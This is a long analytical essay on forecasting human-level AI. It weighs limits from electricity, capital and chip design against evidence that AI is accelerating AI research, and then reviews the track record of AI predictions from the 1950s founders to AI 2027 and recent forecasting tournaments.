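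The difficulty with electricity is getting enough of it to one place. In *Scaling Intelligence*, which Longterm Wiki excerpts, Epoch and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will each draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimated the capacity of all US AI data centers at about 5 gigawatts. Another Epoch projection, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, is that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, 2 million chips and $200 billion. Epoch thought companies could probably get the chips and the money but might not get the power.

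Larger sites also take longer to build. xAI finished its Colossus cluster, which draws about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. Meta expects to complete Hyperion, at more than 1,500 megawatts, in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after starting. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that these longer build times will slow growth. If a tenfold increase takes two years, capacity grows by a factor of 3.2 a year. If it takes four and a half, capacity grows by a factor of only 1.7 a year. As of June 2026, growth in the size of the largest site had not slowed, though the record-setting sites were started when sites were easier to build.

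Training data may run short at about the same time. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of current training methods, predicts that developers will run out of natural text around the end of the decade. They have already turned to "reasoning training", in which a model practices on problems and learns from whether its answers were right. This needs much less human writing, but the essay suggests that it may mostly bring out abilities the model already had. Later results reduce that concern, at least in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but they are weaker evidence about fields where it can't.

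### Money

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. That is up to $740 billion in total, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Much of it pays for chips and buildings that will come into use over the next year or two, so it is good evidence about computing power in 2027. It is poor evidence about 2032, because another four years of growth at the 2026 rate would take the four companies to nearly $8 trillion a year in 2030, roughly a quarter of what the US economy now produces.

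Longer-term commitments are less firm than they look. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports Bloomberg's count of commitments by those four companies and Oracle, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The same article says the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than their businesses bring in. Both could keep building for years by borrowing, but they can no longer pay for faster growth out of current income.

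AI shares then fell. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, dropped 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). A month later it was slightly lower. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reports that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The fall in prices shows that investors expect lower profits, which could come from weaker demand for AI or just from cheaper chips. It doesn't reduce the number of chips already in data centers. It more directly affects companies that need outside money, because they have to give up more of the business to raise the same amount.

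Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, one of those companies, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In August, before the fall in shares, Epoch's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. An earlier Epoch report, *AI in 2030*, had named investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons why growth might depart from its trend, along with regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI that automates its own development.

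### Whether chips can keep improving

Even with a flat budget, a company can buy more computing power each year if chips improve. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that this source of growth is nearly exhausted.

Dettmers argues from the fact that a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient, but they improve the movement of data far less. Most of a modern chip's area therefore already goes to memory, and adding more arithmetic units would achieve little because the memory couldn't keep them supplied. He thinks that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI, reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on features they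 can add only once, such as faster memory and less precise numbers. They have gone from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit, and there is little room to go lower. He expects engineers to run out of ways to improve the connections between chips in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers combines this with a claim about costs. Each equal step of progress in AI takes exponentially more computing, and for years chips improved fast enough to keep costs manageable. Without those improvements, costs grow exponentially too. In December 2025 he thought there was "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He does think AI is useful, and a month later he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text.

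Dan Fu, who leads work on chip software at Together AI, replied that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. He says even state-of-the-art training often uses only about 20% of it, according to Plushcap's summary of Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). In *Research POV* itself, he says designing chips and software together could bring the next tenfold gain. The two debated this in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

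Fu is probably right that there is slack, but it runs out too. Going from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computing by five, equal to 14 months of growth at the fourfold rate. The price record since 2018 is a harder problem for Dettmers. As Astral Codex Ten notes in its review of Cotra's forecast, her assumption about the falling price of computing turned out to be fairly accurate. Dettmers could answer that the one-off features account for the fall. A series of one-off improvements looks like steady improvement until it stops, so the price record can't settle whether he is right about the next few years.

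### Soon, or much later

We can use the formula for turning growth into a date to estimate how these limits would change a forecast. Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, which is 3.6-fold growth in computing multiplied by a factor of 3.0 from better algorithms. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, hardware contributes a factor of 1.32 to the 3.6. Larger budgets and longer training runs contribute the remaining factor of about 2.7.

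Suppose that at the start of 2030 AI is still six orders of magnitude short of human level, and budgets and training times then stop growing. Algorithmic progress might slow down too, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. In the third row below, the rate of algorithmic progress is half as high on a logarithmic scale. The fourth row adds the assumption that Dettmers is right about chips.

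| From 2030 | Spending and run length | Hardware | Algorithms | Total yearly growth | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything continues | 2.7 | 1.32 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 2035 |
| Spending flat | 1 | 1.32 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2040 |
| Spending flat, algorithms slower | 1 | 1.32 | 1.73 | 2.3 | 2046 |
| Hardware stops improving as well | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2055 |

A gap that would have taken six years to close takes 10 to 25 years. *Slowdown After 2028* makes a similar estimate using a different method. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating the roughly six years of scaling after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

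This is why many forecasters expect human-level AI either soon or much later. A forecaster might think the gap at the start of 2027 is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten orders of magnitude. While effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the gap closes by about one order of magnitude a year, so each year has about a 10% chance of being the one in which AI reaches human level. If growth falls to 2.3-fold in 2030, that chance drops to under 4% a year. The forecaster therefore assigns 31% to the three years before 2030 and spreads the next 31% over more than eight years.

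Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 has roughly this shape. He gives AI a 35% chance of arriving in the next US presidential term and a 13% chance in the one after. The second number is lower partly because he puts most of the probability on earlier years. But the chance that AI arrives during a term, if it hasn't arrived before that term starts, also falls from 49% to 35%.

The table gives limited support to doubts about human-level AI this century, since even its last row ends in 2055. To keep a gap of six orders of magnitude open until 2100, growth after 2030 would have to average less than about 1.22 times a year, so algorithms would also have to nearly stop improving. Someone could also believe that the gap is far larger than six orders of magnitude, but that is a claim about what human-level AI requires, not about whether computing power can keep growing.

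### Whether progress has slowed

If computing limits were already holding AI back, test results should show it. Single benchmarks become uninformative once models score near the maximum, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale that can follow models from several years. It included 37 benchmarks when Todd described it in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch believes that a faster trend began in early 2024, when, as Todd points out, people were saying that training on more text had hit a wall.

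In April 2026 Epoch AI reported an acceleration on three of the four measures it tested, which it attributed to reasoning models. It had fitted different curves to past scores and checked which best predicted scores it had held back. The top ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 that month, five points above the record set by GPT-6 Astra, which had launched about two months earlier. At the earlier rate, the expected gain over those two months would have been two or three points.

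A single release can easily mislead, though. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's version of the index, looked at the jump between two models released in February and April 2026. A line fitted with a break at the first model shows progress 4.3 times faster than before. The paper's reading of the chart, about eight points in two months, makes it only about three times faster. All of these measurements show a speedup, but its size depends heavily on the starting point the analyst chooses.

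### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's assessment of Anthropic, the main evidence behind the recent jump in forecasts, tries to separate the speedup from its causes. METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data. They estimate that the pace has roughly doubled (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) from a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

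Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that this may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

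METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speedup, though it thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This challenges Dettmers's argument that even a superintelligence could do little to improve AI because the designs are already close to their physical limits.

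Anthropic said it redacted so much of METR's evidence because the details could help competitors. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that readers got the conclusion without the evidence, and compares what Anthropic said publicly with what it said privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a speedup of more than two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

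If the speedup is real and lasts, it could make up for flat spending. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would turn a threefold yearly gain into a ninefold one. Multiplying that by 1.32 for hardware gives 11.9, slightly more than the total growth in the table's first row. But this assumes AI researchers can keep up the pace without extra computers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that they have done so so far. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but researchers also use computing power to test ideas, and a company has good reason to buy more of it when its researchers become more productive. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow in step, labor accounts for 55% of the gain, which reduces METR's 80% to 44%. Tadepalli's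 own conclusion is that AI's share falls below half. If so, a freeze in spending would also remove much of the acceleration.

How much would remain depends on how well extra researchers can substitute for missing computers. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an article on this dispute, uses a standard formula from economics. With equal weights on computing C and research labor L, both set to 1 today, it is:

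pace of progress = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can do. If computing stays fixed and the number of AI researchers grows without limit, the labor term shrinks to zero and the pace approaches ½^(1/ρ) times today's pace. This ceiling is 32 for ρ = −0.2, close to the article's figure of about 30, but only 2 for ρ = −1. A ceiling of 30 would be high enough for even the fastest forecasts, but if the ceiling were 2, a freeze in computing would soon hold AI research back however capable the AI researchers became.

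## The record of past predictions, optimistic and skeptical

Many people dismiss forecasts of human-level AI because, they say, experts have always predicted it was twenty years away. They reason that if every generation of researchers has made the same prediction and been wrong, the newest forecast deserves little attention, however good its data on chips and budgets.

The record of past predictions is probably the most common reason people dismiss human-level AI, and anyone can check it. Early AI researchers left written predictions, which several people have since collected and studied. Since 2021, forecasters have also made many predictions about AI with specific dates, and a good number of those dates have passed.

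### The founders

Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at Open Philanthropy, traced the best-known early predictions to their sources and read them in context. He found that some of the field's founders were badly overconfident, though less so than the usual quotations suggest.

Herbert Simon, one of those founders, said in a 1957 talk that machines could already think, learn and create. He added that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He gave no date for that, but he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

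In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Skeptics often quote this without its context. In the same passage, Simon listed work he expected people to keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, because machines would have the smallest advantage there. Muehlhauser therefore thinks it isn't clear that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. But people can keep jobs that machines are able to do, as long as the machines are more useful elsewhere, so the passage softens Simon's prediction about employment but not his prediction about capability, which had plainly failed by 1980.

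The mathematician I. J. Good was more explicit. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, with a range of 13 to 30. In 1962 he predicted 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. By 1970 his estimate had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. He described the machine a little differently each time, but his forecasts fit the common complaint that AI is always about twenty years off, since he put it 16 years away in 1962 and 24 years away in 1970.

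Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Neither had happened when he died in 2016.

Minsky denied making the most extreme prediction attributed to him. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky had promised, in three to eight years, "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and in the 1990s he said Darrach had made the quotation up. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the article described demonstrations that never took place.

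Darrach was careless. He misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take between four and four hundred years. But Muehlhauser found no evidence of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, so nobody can be sure what he believed in 1970. The 1967 statement is a better example of Minsky's overconfidence because he published it himself.

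Other people in the field were more careful. In 1960, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners for a period before machines could do much thinking alone. He guessed that this period would last 15 years but allowed that it might be 10 or 500. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a kind of computer that nobody had yet invented. Most early papers on AI gave no date. Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, in which case the surviving predictions make the field look more optimistic than it was.

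A 1972 survey supports him. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Only 27% said within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. By 2022, only the 42% had turned out to be right. The median answer fell between 1992 and 2022, so the group as a whole was too optimistic. But the prediction that skeptics now attribute to experts in general, within 20 years, was the least common of the three.

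### After 1973

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British government, which then ended its support for the research at all but two universities. The American military research agency DARPA cut its AI funding at about the same time. The US government had already stopped funding machine translation after a committee reported in 1966 that there was no useful machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any.

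Skeptics were right about the methods of that period. Programs that looked impressive on carefully simplified problems failed on larger ones. Danny Hillis remembered MIT's AI laboratory as growing explosively when he visited as a student in 1974, but by the time he joined a few years later, "the problems were looking more difficult". Muehlhauser thinks the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was largely right about those methods as early as 1965.

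Researchers noticed the failure too. Muehlhauser concludes that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterward discussed it as a medium-term possibility. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both made their predictions by projecting computing power forward until it matched estimates of the brain's.

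The second AI boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs that applied a specialist's knowledge to a narrow job. One configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Companies oversold these systems but rarely promised a machine that could do everything. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the boom, to warn colleagues that inflated expectations would end badly.

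For about fifteen years, a few famous experts said that AI was roughly twenty years away. Hardly any expert named a date for about two decades after that, so it isn't true that experts have always said AI was twenty years away.

### Ninety-five predictions

The best-known statistical support for the joke comes from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It used a database of 257 statements about AI's future, going back to 1950, that two researchers had compiled from the literature. Ninety-five of these predicted when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when the author gave a range and the year by which the author saw a 50% chance when the author gave probabilities.

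Predictions clustered between 15 and 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions that the paper classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 it classed as non-expert. One explanation is that this range suits the predictors, because it is close enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check during their careers.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate how long the predictor would live. If the law were true, the predicted dates would cluster around the predictors' expected deaths, but only 12 (22%) fell within five years of them. This is evidence against the accusation, which people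 still make.

Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) most damaging finding was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', and like 15 earlier predictions that had already failed. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) showed that the comparison with non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. The column taken to identify experts recorded how each person had reached a prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible method. An expert who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts counted as an expert. Good, Moravec and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was a mistake.

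Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

People working on AGI expected it soonest, perhaps because people choose to work on things they think are possible. Only about a quarter of the predictions by other AI researchers fell in the famous range. But each group contains few predictions, and the sample is lopsided. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in an edited version of the collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

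The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it sounds. The predictions that had failed by 2012 were bound to be fairly short-term, because a prediction made in 1980 that AI would take a hundred years could not have failed by then.

The spreadsheet error doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's general argument. People become good at judgments when they make them often and quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts when AGI will arrive makes a single judgment about a machine that has never existed, and may wait decades to learn whether it was right. Armstrong and Sotala also argue that people predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady work, but not when it depends on a new insight. A forecaster who predicts AGI by projecting growth in computing power is treating AI as steady work, and in their view has to show that it doesn't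 depend on a new insight.

### Recent forecasts

Forecasters can get quick feedback on smaller questions, such as what score AI will reach on a test next year. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. On three other AI tests, two of general knowledge and reading and one of mathematics, superforecasters gave between a 7% and 20% chance to the scores that models reached. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts gave them 24.6%.

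These people were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times more carbon dioxide from the air than the machines did. Across all the tournament's settled questions, on AI and other subjects, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

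In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with events. The largest miss was in mathematics. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, a million-dollar award for solving a famous mathematical problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution that its AI had found to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. A panel of experts had come closer in 2025. Its median member gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that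 AI would solve such a problem soon, the AI critic Gary Marcus called that "pure fantasy".

Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and readers accused him of believing company hype. Even so, most of his forecasts were too low. In August 2025 he predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026. The best AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, close to what he had expected for 2030. Most forecasters did worse. They expected the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that length in April.

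A group that followed AI more closely did better. The forecasting project AI Digest asked 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts for test scores were mostly close. For example, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were too low on a test of computer hacking skills and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

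| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% (2022) | July 2025 |
| AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize kind | AI researchers: about 2054 (December 2024) | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% (August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
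| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: 88% | 80.9% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: 2% | About 0.6% |

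Annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. It matters because a company can train a model to do well on a test more easily than it can make customers pay. Even the AI Digest respondents, who were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone, underestimated revenue by nearly half. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch thinks it was mostly because revenue grew almost fivefold in a single year.

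Todd chose which forecasts to review, and someone else could have picked a more accurate set. But the tournament's organizers found the same pattern using questions they had written years in advance. The pattern has not always held, though. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones. Scott Alexander reviewed those predictions in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* soon after ChatGPT's release and judged their overall pace "just right".

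### The people behind *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo became known as a forecaster for "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay about how he thought the next five years might go. He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through it with him and found it "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo predicted that AI companies would earn back their training costs in 2023. He also predicted that the United States would restrict chip sales to China, but expected this two years later than it happened. For 2025, he predicted that developers would care less about making models bigger than about running them for longer, with several copies checking one another's work, which is close to how AI agents came to work. He also predicted that AI would have no visible effect on economic growth by 2026.

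Kokotajlo got other things wrong. He expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate worlds for liberals and conservatives. He thought new chip factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024, but nearly all ran late. He also expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy; they instead used mathematics, programming and web research. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably lucky to get some of the exact years right, and warned that a detailed story is always less likely to come true than a few careful claims.

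His next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), was far more ambitious. It described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent before the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, while SWE-bench scores and OpenAI's market value were behind. By August, they had raised their estimate to 70–90% based on later data.

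They were grading their own work, and some of the grades depend on awkward choices. For instance, time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a curve from their original model but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Even so, a scenario that many readers took for science fiction came closer than most of the sober forecasts. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. This speedup is one of many measures, but the rest of the scenario depends on it.

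Newspapers had meanwhile reported that the group was backing down, but much of that coverage mistook the original most likely year for a median and compared it with newer medians, which made the change look bigger than it was. The group set the scenario in 2027 because Kokotajlo thought that was the most likely year, but his median was already 2028. Alexander, a co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile.

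The forecasts had moved, though. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of both men's median dates for AGI. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved those dates about a year and a half earlier, and the table's last row shows the new dates.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
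|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

A skeptic can find the old joke in this table, because Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later in the two years between January 2024 and January 2026. Even a perfect forecaster's median would normally move somewhat, because each year that passes without AGI removes the earliest dates from the distribution. If the yearly chance of AGI never changed, the median would move one year later every year. That could explain about two of Kokotajlo's three and a half years, and the rest was a change of mind. He attributed the first part of that change mainly to an argument that AI that does well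 on benchmarks still has a large gap to cover before it can do real research.

Lifland made the opposite mistake for longer. Between 2021 and April 2025 he moved his date earlier five times, from 2060 to 2031. A good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, because a forecaster who knows which way the next one will go should make it now. Five revisions in the same direction suggest he was reacting too slowly. In 2021 he had been discounting short timelines because he thought people who work on AI were biased toward them. This milder version of the skeptics' argument made his forecasts worse.

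Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts in April 2026. They had assumed that time horizons doubled every five and a half months, but new data persuaded them that the figure was closer to four or four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, from three years to one. He did so because a new Anthropic model had impressed him, which makes this change harder for others to check.

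### Optimists who missed

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that nobody on stage objected.

The ten years are now up. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. The Mayo Clinic employs 55% more of them than it did in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that US government statisticians expect employment in the field to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, faster than the average occupation. If medical schools had taken Hinton's advice,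 hospitals would have run short of radiologists as demand for scans was rising.

Gans rightly separates Hinton's advice, which was bad, from his prediction that AI would outperform people at the same tasks. Salaries aren't a direct test of that prediction, since hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if software read every scan better. But Hinton drew a conclusion about jobs from a claim about one ability, and that conclusion was wrong.

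Self-driving cars are a similar case. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. A competitor, Waymo, did open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix that year, and it gradually expanded to several other cities. In his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo predicted that there would be no self-driving cars at all, which was too pessimistic.

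The most quoted recent failed prediction is from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in twelve. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, reported it as a threat to thousands of jobs. When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot about the prediction, and it gave the prediction an "F". A month later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested the most generous interpretation, that Amodei had meant only his own company, and concluded that even this was probably false.

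Judgments of the forecast softened with time. On its first anniversary, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) guessed that AI was writing at least 90% of all new lines of code. That guess looks high, since Anthropic's figure for its own code was 80% four months later. Still, going from a small share to 80% in sixteen months is a large change. Todd's rule is to expect something in six to eighteen months when the head of an AI company says it will happen in six. Amodei's 90% forecast roughly fits that rule, though by July 2026 the eighteen months were nearly over.

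### What a failed forecast proves

Every forecast of human-level AI whose date has passed has failed, but this would be true however good the forecasters were, because the failures continue until the first correct forecast. Before the first powered flight, everyone who had predicted an earlier date for it was wrong too. Predictions that AGI is far off can't be proved wrong until it arrives, so until then a count of expired forecasts can only include the optimists' mistakes.

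A better test is whether the wait has been longer than the optimists should have expected. Suppose someone in 1960 thought there was an even chance of AI within 20 years, with the same chance each year, about 3.4%. The probability of then waiting 66 years without success is 0.5^(66/20), or about 10%. For someone who thought there was an even chance within 50 years, it is about 40%. The long wait is therefore about four times as likely on the slower view, which is evidence against Simon's and Good's predictions, though not overwhelming.

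How much this counts against forecasters in 2026 depends on how much they have in common with Simon and Good. The founders relied mainly on a belief that intelligence would turn out to be simple. Some thought a program that could play great chess would have captured the essence of human thought. They also had almost no computing power. Shannon noted in 1963 that the largest simulated networks had a few thousand nerve cells, while the brain was thought to have ten billion (the real number is about 86 billion). Anyone who had projected computing power forward in 1960 would have concluded that human-level AI was many decades away. Later forecasts made this way have had mixed results. Moravec expected too much from raw processing speed, and Cotra's forecast of 2050 now looks too late.

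The founders' mistakes are most relevant to forecasters who argue from a single impressive ability, and less relevant to those who extend a measured trend. Trend forecasts are more naturally compared with each other, and since 2022 they have mostly been too low. A skeptic who thinks past errors should guide us has to count these errors too.

The predictions have also erred in both directions. Simon's date for chess was 30 years too early, and the AI researchers' date for a great mathematical problem was 28 years too late. Recently, people have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests and overestimate how fast institutions and physical things would change, as with radiology departments, chip factories and public opinion. An analyst at Open Philanthropy found part of this pattern in an earlier forecasting tournament with cash prizes, where people underestimated progress on benchmarks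 but overestimated growth in computing power, research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Revenue no longer fits this pattern, because it has grown faster than almost anyone expected.

The recent misses are also not fully independent. Todd attributes many of his to misjudging whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. A forecaster who underestimated the pace in this way would have been too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons. So a dozen bad forecasts may come from two or three separate mistakes, and if the trend slowed, the same people could be too high on all of these measures next year.

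Even a perfect record of predicting test scores would not show that someone can predict AGI. Computers mastered chess without coming close to general intelligence, and by 1982 *Fortune* was warning about the "first-step fallacy" of assuming that success with a simple system leads to a truly intelligent one. Today's models do well on many different tests at once, which chess programs never did, but people still dispute how much is missing. Epoch points out that this explains much of the disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil thinks the scores say less about progress toward AGI, so the two could agree about next year's scores and still disagree by many years about when AGI will arrive.

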